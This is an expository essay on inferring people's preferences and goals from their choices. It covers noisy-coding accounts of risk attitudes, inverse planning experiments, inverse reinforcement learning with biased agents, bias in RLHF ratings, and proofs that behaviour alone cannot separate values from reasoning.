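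In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) objected that the questions were meant to train people, who made fewer errors as they went on, and that the result depended on using medians. Even among people who made no errors, the average valuation of mirrors differed from the correct one in the direction of prospect theory on every task. About three quarters of the wrong valuations were in that direction, and the correlation was similarly strong.

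This reply shows that the errors tend to go in one direction, but not that a shared difficulty in valuing lotteries causes them. If people answered at random on a scale from $0 to $25, 90% of their answers would err in the direction prospect theory predicts when the true value was $2.50 or $22.50, and 75% would when it was $6.25 or $18.75. Careless answers could therefore produce an imbalance of three to one or more.

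In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) checked in each task whether people were confused. In their main experiment, 999 people chose between bags of coloured tickets. In the risky tasks, the payment depended on the ticket drawn. In the risk-free tasks, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, which people had to calculate. Before each choice, many participants filled in a table of how likely each colour was and what it paid. In risky tasks with one certain option, this group chose the certain option 74% of the time, although the gamble paid more on average in about half the tasks. In the risk-free tasks, the same tendency was much weaker when people understood that there was no risk. Bernheim and colleagues concluded that earlier studies found similar choices in risky and riskless tasks mainly because people mistook the riskless tasks for lotteries.

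That is a serious problem for the argument from mirrors, but it doesn't show that caution is a true preference. People who filled in the table correctly were slightly more cautious about lotteries than those who made errors, which seems to favour the view that caution is a preference. However, in the risk-free tasks, where the right answer was known, people who filled in the table correctly still made a substantial share of the bad choices. A defender of noisy coding could add that people tend to do exact arithmetic in a riskless task but judge a lottery intuitively, and that only intuitive judgement uses the noisy signals.

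Asking people how confident they are in a choice also doesn't show whether a bias lies in what they want or in how they see their options. When participants were less than fully confident in a risky choice, the most common main reason was that their chosen option might turn out badly. Low confidence often reflected the risk in the gamble rather than doubt about having chosen well.

### What large datasets can settle

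The results of small experiments often fit many theories, so some researchers have run much larger experiments. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues published people's choices between gambles in nearly 10,000 pairs. They trained neural networks on the data, restricting each network to the form of a particular theory, such as expected utility or prospect theory. With this much data, the most successful interpretable model used more than one utility curve and more than one probability-weighting curve, and mixed them according to the gambles on offer. A person described by such a model has no single attitude to risk that applies to every choice.

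In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues modelled choices beyond gambles with Centaur, a language model further trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models in almost every experiment. Critics doubted that it produced its answers the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could repeat back 256 digits, whereas people typically manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an instruction to pick a particular option, and found that Centaur often still gave the answer that suited the original task.

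Even a model that predicted people's choices perfectly would not tell us what they prefer. A model trained on choices learns to reproduce hasty miscalculations as accurately as considered preferences, because both appear in the data as the option someone picked.

### A preference to respect or an error to correct

The same choice may show a preference that others should respect or an error that they should help to correct, and the theories disagree about which. Suppose someone takes a certain $10 over an even chance of $23, which is worth $11.50 on average. If the person dislikes risk, a friend choosing for them should also take the $10. If Khaw and colleagues are right, the person wants the most money on average and took the $10 by mistake, so the friend should choose the gamble.

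*A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) gives a third reading, in which people subtract a penalty for complexity from a lottery's expected utility. On this reading, someone who avoids a complicated lottery is following their preferences, which include a dislike of complexity. Oprea would attribute much of this behaviour to error.

Calling a choice an error can also be misleading, because in the noisy-coding model the person uses the best possible rule for the signals they have. Bernheim and colleagues therefore prefer "improvable", for a choice that a planner would change if the planner had the same information, knew exactly what the person wanted and could optimise perfectly. A shortcut that saves the person more effort than it costs in money can be improvable without being a mistake.

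A researcher's assumptions about error can also change conclusions about whole groups. *The gender gap in risk-taking disappears when economists account for guessing* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which 2,204 Chinese schoolchildren aged 10 and 11 chose between guaranteed tokens and gambles. Reading choices directly as preferences can make girls seem generally more averse to risk than boys. When the economists allowed for mistakes and guessing, that general gap disappeared, and any remaining difference depended on the size of the reward.

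## Inferring goals by inverting a model of the person

An onlooker who wants to know what someone values has to work backwards from what that person does. This takes a model of the planner, meaning the process, rational or not, that turns a person's wishes and beliefs into actions. With such a model, Bayes' rule gives a probability for each possible goal:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

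Psychologists call this inverse planning because it infers goals from actions, whereas planning chooses actions to achieve goals. The model of how a person plans gives the likelihood of their actions under each possible goal, so if that model is wrong, the inferred goals can be wrong too.

### A turn at a junction

Suppose a woman is walking either to the post office or to the park. If she turns left at a junction, she will reach the post office in 2 minutes or the park in 5. If she turns right, the post office is 4 minutes away and the park is 3. Each minute of walking lowers her utility by one unit, and she chooses by the softmax rule with b = 0.5. If she wants the post office, left is better by 2 units, and she turns left with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%. If she wants the park, right is better by 2 units, and she turns left with probability 27%.

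When she turns left, the likelihood ratio in favour of the post office is 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, so an onlooker who started with even odds should assign the post office a probability of 73%. On a sunny day, the onlooker might start with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the park. The left turn then raises the probability of the post office only from 20% to 40%, and a second turn with the same likelihood ratio raises it to 65%.

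The answer also depends on how consistent the onlooker thinks she is. With a b of 2, she would take the shorter way 98% of the time, and one left turn on the sunny day would raise the probability that she is going to the post office from 20% to 93%. Her beliefs matter too, because if she wrongly thinks roadworks have closed the road to the right, she will turn left whichever place she wants, and the turn is no evidence of her goal.

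### How people judge one another's goals

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people infer goals this way. Sixteen people watched clips of a dot, which the experimenters described as an intelligent alien, moving through a maze with three marked goals. Each of the 99 clips stopped partway, and people rated how likely each goal was. In the model, longer steps reduced the alien's utility more, and the alien chose its steps by the softmax rule.

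The most informative clips had a wall with a gap in it. The shortest way to goal B led through the gap, so an alien that walked round the wall was probably not heading for B. In these clips, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the last few steps fit both goals equally well. Someone who looked only at the latest step would have rated A and B the same.

Another 16 people saw longer paths and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. The table shows how closely four models' predictions correlated with people's average ratings in the two experiments.

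| Assumption about the alien | Goal at the end of the clip | Goal at an earlier point |
|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| It may stop somewhere on the way to its goal | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| It may change its goal | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| It wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The rule in the last row did almost as well as the best model because the two make similar predictions for most paths. The main evidence for inverse planning therefore comes from the clips with gaps, where the simple rule made its largest errors. The best-fitting probability that the alien would change its goal after a step was also 25% in one experiment and 65% in the other, so the researchers had to fit the observers' assumptions to each task.

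In the earlier experiments, the aliens always knew the whole maze, so observers only had to infer their goals. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, studied observers who had to infer beliefs as well. In one clip, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and returns to the Korean one. Observers concluded that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the clip.

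Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 clips. The full model's predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. These correlations fell to 0.72 and about zero when the researchers assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, and to 0.75 and 0.10 when they assumed that he did not mind how far he walked. A rule based on the direction of movement did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but worse on desires (0.62), even though the researchers had fitted ten weights for it.

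The correlation of 0.91 is weaker evidence for the model than 73 clips would suggest, because the clips fell into seven types, such as "checks behind the building and comes back", and ratings of desire hardly varied within a type. Once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual clips did not reliably correlate with those ratings. They also left out five clips that no rational student could have produced, so the result does not cover behaviour that is irrational under the model.

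In another experiment, Baker and colleagues told people which food a student preferred and asked them to infer from the student's walk where three food carts stood. The model's correlation with people's answers was again 0.91, compared with 0.61 for a rule based on movement. People can therefore use someone's behaviour to learn about parts of the world that only that person can see.

These experiments show that observers infer goals much as the model does, at least in simple mazes. Whether those inferences are correct can't be tested this way, because the dot on the screen has no real desires to check them against. If real people plan badly, an observer who expects efficient planning will misread their goals.

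### The same idea in engineering

Engineers took up the problem because it is hard to tell a machine what to do. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, but somebody first has to write the reward function, which plays the role that utility plays for a person. Writing one is easy for a game with a score but hard for a task like driving well. Stuart Russell proposed in 1998 that a program could instead learn the reward function by watching an expert, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Russell published algorithms for it in 2000.

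A program could also copy the expert's actions, which works well if it has plenty of examples and meets only familiar situations. On an unfamiliar road, it has no examples to copy, but a program that has learned what the driver was trying to achieve can still work out what to do.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the expert understands the situation and chooses the best action, apart from random errors. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, were among the first to replace this assumption with a model of specific human failings. Their example is someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette, so the smoking is a poor guide to what they value.

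### Naive and sophisticated planners

Evans and colleagues allowed for two failings, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter's preferences change as a reward gets closer, and their behaviour depends on whether they anticipate the change. A naive planner expects their preferences to stay the same, while a sophisticated planner knows that a temptation will be harder to resist when it is near, and plans around it.

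Suppose Alice and Beth both like a vegetarian café better than a doughnut shop. Doughnuts give 9 units of utility on arrival and −7 one step later, when the regret sets in, for a total of 2. The café gives 4 on arrival and 4 a step later, a total of 8. The doughnut shop is three steps away and the café is two steps beyond it. If anything t steps away has its value divided by 1 + t, then at the start

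doughnuts = 9/4 − 7/5 = 0.85

café = 4/6 + 4/7 = 1.24

Both women would rather go to the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, however, the values are

doughnuts = 9/1 − 7/2 = 5.5

café = 4/3 + 4/4 = 2.3

Alice, who is naive, sets off for the café by the shortest route and ends up eating doughnuts. Beth, who is sophisticated, knows that she would do the same on that route. A longer route of seven steps avoids the doughnut shop. From the start, reaching the café that way is worth 4/8 + 4/9, or 0.94, which is still more than the 0.85 for the doughnuts, so she takes the longer route.

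In the general model, the value of an action at a delay of d steps is

value(action, d) = U(action)/(1 + kd) + expected value of what follows, at delay d + 1

where k sets how steeply the person discounts. To work out what follows, the planner has to predict their own later choices. Naive planners imagine a later self who chooses as if the delay were still d + 1. Sophisticated planners imagine a later self for whom the delay is zero, and this is how both kinds really choose when the moment comes.

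### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

To invert the model, Evans and colleagues described each possible person by the utility they get from each restaurant, their beliefs about which ones are open, how steeply they discount (if at all), whether they are naive or sophisticated, and how noisily they choose. They treated every value within a set range as equally likely at the start. They then used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each combination, so evidence about one feature could change the conclusion about another.

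In their version of Alice's walk, an identical doughnut shop stood nearer to her starting point. If she had simply wanted doughnuts, she would have gone there. Under the model, she was therefore either choosing very noisily or naive. If she was naive, she must have valued the café more than doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them.

Beth may also have taken the detour because she wanted noodles and didn't know that the noodle shop along it was closed. The detour suggests that she likes noodles a great deal if she believed the shop was open, but it is no evidence of how much she likes them if she knew it was closed.

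In one case, the same person went out three times, eating doughnuts on two outings and taking the long route to the café on the other. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, although counting visits would suggest doughnuts, because a sophisticated planner who feared temptation would have a reason for the detour. This probability was higher when very noisy choice had a lower prior probability. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as noise.

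Once self-control is a possible explanation, two visits out of three are weak evidence against a preference for the café. The example does not show that the person prefers the café, because a probability of 0.59 is still close to even odds.

### What human judges made of the same walks

In one experiment, Evans and colleagues showed 120 people two outings that suggested a preference for the café, then asked them to rate explanations for Alice's or Beth's walk. The highest-rated explanation was that Alice gave in to temptation, and for Beth's walk, that she avoided it. This was a fairly easy test, because the earlier outings had made a simple liking for doughnuts less plausible.

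In another experiment, people saw no earlier outings and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. This time, people mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs or ordinary preferences, such as not knowing about the nearer doughnut shop or liking the farther one better. The model also ranked temptation below these, because temptation explains the walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range. The model's three leading explanations for each walk were the same as people's.

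Fifty other people saw the three outings, and 54% of them concluded that the person preferred the café. The published margin of error is 7 percentage points, but with 50 people that is about one standard error, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 40% to 68%. The result therefore doesn't show that most people would side with the café, though it does show that many people don't infer preferences by counting visits, since a count would have favoured doughnuts. The 54% also matches the model's 0.59 only loosely, because it measures how many people reached the conclusion, not how probable each of them thought it was.

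Evans and colleagues used human judgement as the standard because nobody knows the true preferences of a character in a diagram, and they said finding a better standard was a priority. Later researchers mostly simulated people whose rewards they had chosen, so they could check the inferred rewards against the true ones.

### When the model of the person is wrong

If Alice turned into the doughnut shop on nine evenings out of ten, an onlooker who used the softmax rule with a b of 1 would infer that doughnuts were worth ln 9, or 2.2 units, more to her than the café. In fact they are worth 6 units less than the café. Watching her for another hundred evenings would make the onlooker surer of the wrong answer. Rohin Shah explained the general problem in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan: mistakes are random in a softmax model, so anyone using it to interpret a repeated mistake will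 tend to conclude that the person wanted the result.

One remedy is to list people's biases and build them into the model of the person, but the list is long and incomplete. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Rohin Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the planner from behaviour instead. They trained a neural network on the behaviour of simulated people with biases. The network took a small grid world and a reward function as inputs and produced a plan.

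When the researchers fitted the planner and the rewards together with no further assumptions, the two reproduced the behaviour, but the rewards were close to arbitrary. A program that pursued them earned about zero on average, as Filan's interview explains. The researchers therefore tried adding two kinds of information. In one version, they assumed that people are nearly rational, so they first trained the planner network to plan perfectly and then adjusted it to fit the observed behaviour. In the other, they gave it the true rewards for half of the tasks, so it could learn the biases from those and apply them to the rest.

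Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and using it instead of an exact one lost much more accuracy than learning gained. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, researchers would need to combine flexible learning with what psychologists know about bias.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much reward inference depends on a correct model of the person. They simulated various biases by changing the equation that defines optimal planning. Modelling a systematically biased person as only noisy could give worse results than keeping the prior. But with the correct model, a biased person's behaviour could reveal more about their rewards than a perfectly rational person's.

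Imagine someone in a doughnut shop who could walk to a café and doesn't mind the walk. If they are perfectly patient, they will go whenever they like the café better, however far away it is, so their choices show only which place they prefer. Suppose instead that they divide the café's value by 1 + t when it is t steps away. If they go when it is three steps away but not when it is four, the café must be worth between four and five times as much to them as the doughnuts. To infer how strongly the person prefers the café, an onlooker has to know how impatient they are.

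No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how much small errors in the model affect the inferred reward. Suppose someone picks the worse of two options once in a thousand choices. With a b of 1, the softmax rule implies a gap in utility of 6.9. If they pick it once in a million choices, the gap is 13.8. The behaviour differs in only about one choice in a thousand, yet the second gap is twice the first. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that small biases can in the worst case cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also found reasonable conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so that more accurate models of people would reliably lead to better inference.

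### Limited attention and unreliable memory

More recent work focuses on particular mental limits. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who can't attend to everything on the road. Before setting off, a driver selects the objects that seem worth keeping in mind, partly by how much they matter for the route and partly by habit. For example, someone who has mostly driven in southern California may ignore ice. The driver then plans perfectly, as if the ignored objects did not exist.

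An onlooker who assumes the driver is paying full attention might conclude that such a driver likes ice. Banerjee and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated drives past two icy patches between traffic cones. They gave standard inverse reinforcement learning the driver's true rewards and let it add a liking for ice. The best-fitting simulated driver with this liking drove erratically, sometimes missed the destination, and mostly crossed only one of the patches, while the original driver had crossed each about equally often. So none of the forms of liking for ice that they allowed could reproduce the behaviour caused by inattention.

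The researchers used the attention model to try to recover the habits of 1,000 simulated drivers from 125 drives each. They could estimate habits concerning ice and cones well, but not those concerning parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers attended to the cars whatever their habit, so the habit had little effect on their driving. The method also worked in ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads, where about 12 minutes of driving per driver was enough. But these drivers were simulated too, and the researchers knew what rewards the drivers were pursuing. The researchers have not yet shown that the method can infer goals and attention together, or that it works on human drivers.

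Forgetting can make behaviour look confused in a similar way. Someone who checks the same drawer three times for a phone may be acting sensibly on a bad memory. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated people who could look at an object in one room and then had to walk from memory to the matching end of a corridor. At each step, they had a fixed chance of losing each memory of the object. With perfect memory, they looked once and went straight there. With a 40% chance of forgetting, they looked several times before leaving, and with a 70% chance they sometimes turned back to check. Those who would forget at once guessed without looking.

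A program estimated these people's chance of forgetting from their walks, updating the estimate after each step. Its average error fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78, and ended at 0.0087 on a scale from 0 to 1. Early on, it could not always tell a 40% chance of forgetting from a 60% one, since both produce similar walks. An assistant that used the estimates learned to leave people with good memories alone, to remind forgetful people of what they had seen, and to tell those with almost no memory where to go. The program was given the layout and the form that forgetting took, so it had only one number to estimate, but a real assistant would have to infer much more.

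### People who are still learning what they like

All these models treat a person's way of choosing as fixed. But someone who has just started watching films may try every genre before discovering that they like thrillers, so their early choices are weak evidence of their tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) proved results about what an observer can infer in such cases.

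If the onlooker assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best option shrinks to zero, they can identify the best option and little else. Guessing that the person's last choice is the best option does almost as well as the person. But if someone ends up watching only thrillers, the onlooker can't tell whether that person likes comedies almost as much.

The onlooker can learn more if the person settles into the softmax rule. Suppose 60% of a viewer's choices are thrillers, 30% are comedies and 10% are documentaries. With a b of 1, a thriller is worth ln 2, or 0.69 units, more than a comedy, and a comedy is worth ln 3, or 1.10 units, more than a documentary. Occasional choices of a second-best film are therefore useful evidence. The viewer's early experiments distort these shares, but they matter less as the record grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the onlooker's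 average error shrinks towards zero if the viewer learns quickly enough, although their guarantee is weak when some options are chosen very rarely. The onlooker still has to know b, and the researchers acknowledge that real people are unlikely to follow the softmax rule exactly.

### Bias in the ratings that train language models

Companies that train language models also infer rewards from human choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to assign scores that explain their choices. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. The standard assumption is that raters choose by the softmax rule, with scores in place of utilities and the same b for every comparison. So if raters commit the conjunction fallacy, for example, the reward model learns to give the fallacious answer a higher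 score.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let b vary instead. They had a language model estimate how likely it was that a bias had influenced each choice, and set b lower when the estimate was higher. When b is near zero, the reward model learns almost nothing from the comparison.

They tested this on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, with simulated ratings that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A small language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before training on these ratings, about 1.8% after standard training, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted b. The result for standard training is far below the 25% of ratings that favoured the unbiased answer, because a model trained to maximise its score keeps choosing the answer most raters preferred. When five ratings out of six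 favoured the biased answer, the model gave the unbiased answer 53.5% of the time with the adjusted b and about 1.8% with standard training.

For a question with three biased ratings and one unbiased one, the unbiased answer gets the higher score only if its rating has more than three times the weight of each biased rating. The method therefore depends on the judge. For the 21 biases the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, unbiased answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with standard training. For the four it recognised less than 55% of the time, they rose by no more than one point. The researchers had also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it tended to pick the wrong answer.

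Lowering b discards suspect ratings. A correct model of the bias could in principle extract information from them, as Chan and colleagues showed for simulated planners, but it would have to specify how each bias changes a rater's choice. No one has shown that the judge would do as well with real raters, whose biases may be less obvious than those in questions designed to provoke them.

The test also used questions for which the researchers could designate one answer as less biased. That is easy for the Linda problem, where the rules of probability determine which answer is correct. Horter and colleagues also mention loss aversion and impatience as biases that could distort ratings, but researchers disagree about whether these are mistakes. A judge that gave less weight to ratings influenced by them might be discarding what the raters really wanted.

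## What behaviour alone cannot reveal about values

Every method of inferring goals starts from assumptions about how the person thinks. Several results show that even unlimited observation of behaviour would not remove the need for these assumptions, because behaviour alone does not show both what people want and how they reason.

### Beliefs and desires in the same product

Suppose a street trader has room for either sunglasses or umbrellas. She gives a dry day a probability of 0.8. Sunglasses are worth 5 units of utility to her on a dry day and umbrellas are worth 10 on a wet one, and neither is worth anything in the wrong weather. The expected utilities are

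sunglasses = 0.8 × 5 = 4

umbrellas = 0.2 × 10 = 2

Another trader gives a dry day a probability of only 0.4 and values the sunglasses at 10 and the umbrellas at 3.33. For him the products are 0.4 × 10 and 0.6 × 3.33, which are again 4 and 2. Both traders take the sunglasses, and if they follow the softmax rule with the same b, they take them equally often.

Watching them choose between other goods may not help. If he values everything twice as much as she does on dry days and a third as much on wet days, these factors always cancel the difference in their beliefs. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the general rule. If probabilities μ(s) and utilities u(s) explain a person's choices, where s is a state of the world such as rain, then so do any other probabilities μ′(s) above zero, with utilities

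u′(s) = u(s) × μ(s) / μ′(s)

Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that utility is state-independent, meaning that a dollar is worth the same to a person whatever happens. Only one set of probabilities then fits the person's choices. But the assumption is often implausible. In Tsakas's example, an illness has paralysed a man, and his wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. With the insurance, she would lose $10,000 if he recovers and gain $90,000 if he does not. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, her indifference implies that she gives recovery a probability of 90%. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her when he is well enough to enjoy it with her, the implied probability is 82%, and if it is worth nine times as much, 50%.

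Leonard Savage, whose theory derives probabilities from choices, admitted the problem in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Some theorists thought there was no problem, because all the combinations predict the same choices. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, replies that people want to know beliefs for reasons other than predicting choices. For example, an investor asks a housing expert about future prices to make her own decision, and doesn't care which house the expert will buy.

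Tsakas's solution is to have the wife bet on which treatment her husband received. Suppose he enters a trial that gives him a 50% chance of getting a new drug and otherwise a placebo. She bets once assuming he recovers and once assuming he doesn't. Under either assumption, she has no reason to care which treatment he took, so money is worth the same to her whether it was the drug or the placebo, and her bet reveals her belief. Suppose her bets imply a 40% probability that he took the placebo if he recovered and 67% if he didn't. Only one pair of beliefs fits both numbers, a 50% chance of recovery with the placebo and 75% with the drug. The researcher wanted the 50%, since a placebo doesn't change his chance of recovery.

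This calculation assumes that the wife follows Bayes' rule. If she gave the evidence from his recovery only half its proper weight, her bets would be 45% and 59%, and the researcher would conclude that she put the chance of recovery at 57%. Tsakas suggests measuring such errors separately and correcting for them. The method still needs assumptions, but they are weaker than the one it replaces, that she values money equally whether or not her husband is well.

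### One behaviour, many planners

In the traders' case, the onlooker knew that both traders maximised expected utility. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an onlooker could infer without knowing how rational the person is. They gave the onlooker the person's policy, a list of what the person would do in every situation, so that further observation could add nothing. A planner p and a reward function R explain the person if p(R), the policy the planner produces from R, is the person's policy.

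For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. This is easy to prove, because one such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Take Alice, who would rather eat at the café but gives in to doughnuts on the way. All of these pairs predict exactly what she does:

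| Planner | What Alice values |
|---|---|
| Underestimates temptation | The café more than doughnuts |
| Always does what she values most | Whatever she in fact does |
| Always does what she values least | The opposite of whatever she in fact does |
| Acts from habit, whatever she values | Nothing |
| Does what the first planner would do with the opposite values | Doughnuts more than the café |

The last row comes from reversing both the planner and the reward function, which can be done for any pair. For any planner p, the reversed planner −p treats each reward function as if its sign were flipped. Applying −p to −R therefore gives the same behaviour as applying p to R, because the two reversals cancel. So for every account of what someone wants, the opposite account fits their behaviour equally well when paired with the reversed planner.

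An assistant that acted on the wrong row could do great harm. Mindermann and Armstrong use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the assistant does, its shortfall would be at least half the worst possible under some reward function. Behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function, so the assistant can't exclude that one.

### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

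Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing, and they show that the planner who hates everything she does isn't complicated by this measure, even though she seems very contrived.

A program for any planner and reward function that together explain Alice's behaviour can be turned into a program for the behaviour itself by adding one short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function. So no such pair can have a program much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour. The perfect maximiser in the table adds only a few lines to that shortest program, for a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the program does and 0 to everything else, and a planner that picks the highest reward. The perfect minimiser needs two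 more minus signs. Both are therefore about as simple as any explanation of Alice's behaviour can be.

The proof depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language that gave the true pair the shortest possible name and every other pair a very long one, so Mindermann and Armstrong limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which steps like reversing a sign are short. Nobody has a general definition of a reasonable language, but requiring such steps to be short is not demanding.

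They also conjecture that the true pair is considerably longer than these degenerate ones, and argue for this without proving it. The true pair has to specify the size of every bias, including why anchoring affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, between cultures and sometimes from one day to the next, so a record of someone's behaviour can't settle which of their actions are rational.

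This is the weakest part of the case. The true pair could be very long and still be the shortest description that produces the behaviour, because human behaviour is complicated too. If brains contain something like goals and a procedure for pursuing them, specifying those might be the shortest way to describe what people do. But the argument from reversed signs would still hold, because the true pair and its sign-reversed version differ in length by at most a few symbols, and which is shorter depends on the language used to describe them, not on Alice.

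Physics also has theories that no evidence can tell apart, but with preferences the choice between such theories has practical consequences. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use either theory and get the same results. One reader's example for preferences was a machine that observes that people who try heroin then behave as though they want it, and infers that everybody else is making a mistake by abstaining. A machine that treated taking heroin as the mistake could predict the same behaviour but would act very differently.

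People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions specify what counts as approximately rational behaviour or which wishes are likely. One example is "If someone regrets a choice soon afterwards, it was probably a mistake". This assumption could favour the first row of the table over the second, provided that the onlooker also trusts Alice's regret. The theorems therefore still allow an onlooker to infer values, but only with such assumptions.

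### Better prediction and better understanding

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had reached a similar conclusion by considering a simplified version of the problem, the "easy goal inference problem". Given unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations, the task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thought that this was still wide open, and that it would be hard even if the person were making simple decisions in a toy world.

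Christiano's main argument is that predictive accuracy, the usual standard for judging models, is not enough when we want a machine to improve on a person's decisions. A machine that acts on a perfect model of a person will do exactly what the person would have done, mistakes included. To do better, it needs a theory of the person's mistakes to separate the behaviour it should keep from the behaviour it should discard, which is why Christiano calls that theory "the main affair". We can't use predictive accuracy to choose the theory, because a model can treat an action as a mistake instead of something the person wanted without changing any of its predictions.

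He also doesn't expect anyone to write the theory down soon. People are not rational agents with some noise added, and he doubts that describing all their departures from rationality would be easier than describing their behaviour completely. The human brain might be best described as optimised for reproduction, which isn't what most people mean by their values. Progress in cognitive science could also show that the question of what the brain is optimised for has no definite answer.

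With limited data, the model that predicts behaviour best can be wrong about values. Suppose a woman recovering from a knee injury does dull exercises for 99 mornings and stops on the hundredth, when she can run again. A model in which she enjoys the exercises is false, but it predicts every morning except the last, so it is 99% accurate. Another model correctly represents her as disliking the exercises and wanting to run, but is only 95% accurate because it predicts that she will skip five mornings when she is tired. Anyone who chose by accuracy would prefer the false model, and an assistant that used it would encourage her to keep doing the exercises indefinitely.

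A new situation could reveal this error. If a doctor offered an injection that healed the knee at once, she would take it and stop exercising, which the false model doesn't predict. But no new situation would reveal some other errors. A smoker who believes he will always relapse might refuse every treatment. A model in which he values smoking would then predict his behaviour correctly in all circumstances, though he may wish he had never started.

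Christiano accepted that inferring goals can work in narrow domains, where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. His example was driving between two places, as opposed to designing a city. Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a success of this kind in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and scenery, and improved the quality of Google Maps' recommended routes by 16–24%.

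### A bias that looks like a different world

Mindermann and Armstrong allowed every conceivable planner, including absurd ones. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a much more ordinary uncertainty can also prevent an observer from inferring someone's values. It considers a person who repeatedly chooses between options, learns from each result by Bayes' rule, and sometimes misperceives the results.

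Take a man who buys coffee every morning from one of two cafés. Café A's coffee is good 80% of the time and café B's 50% of the time. He recognises a good coffee as good with probability u, which is 0.9, and mistakes a bad one for a good one with probability v, which is 0.3. If a café's coffee is good with probability μ, it seems good to him with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

This gives

café A = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78

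café B = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60

A second customer, a woman with perfect perception, lives in another town, where the cafés serve good coffee 78% and 60% of the time. Each café seems good to her as often as its counterpart seems good to the first customer. If the two also start with the same prior and choose in the same way, they learn the same things and are equally likely to make any given series of choices. An onlooker who sees only which cafés they visit can never do better than chance at telling which customer has the bias. In simulations with 10,000 customers of each kind, standard classifiers were right 50% of the time, even after 800 choices.

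The proof assumes that the observer can't see the results of the choices. Someone who tasted the coffee could compare its real quality with the customer's reactions, and in the simulations an observer who saw the results could tell the users apart. The confusion in the example is also fairly mild. As long as u is greater than v, the better café still seems better, so the customer will tend to settle on it. An observer who assumed he was unbiased would put the gap in quality at 18 percentage points instead of 30, but would still rank the cafés correctly.

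Confirmation bias can do more damage. In Biechy and colleagues' model, people always recognise good results, but the more confident they are in an option, the more often they mistake its bad results for good ones. As a result, they can stick with the worse option forever. In one simulation, biased people had lost 17 times as much as unbiased people by the thousandth choice.

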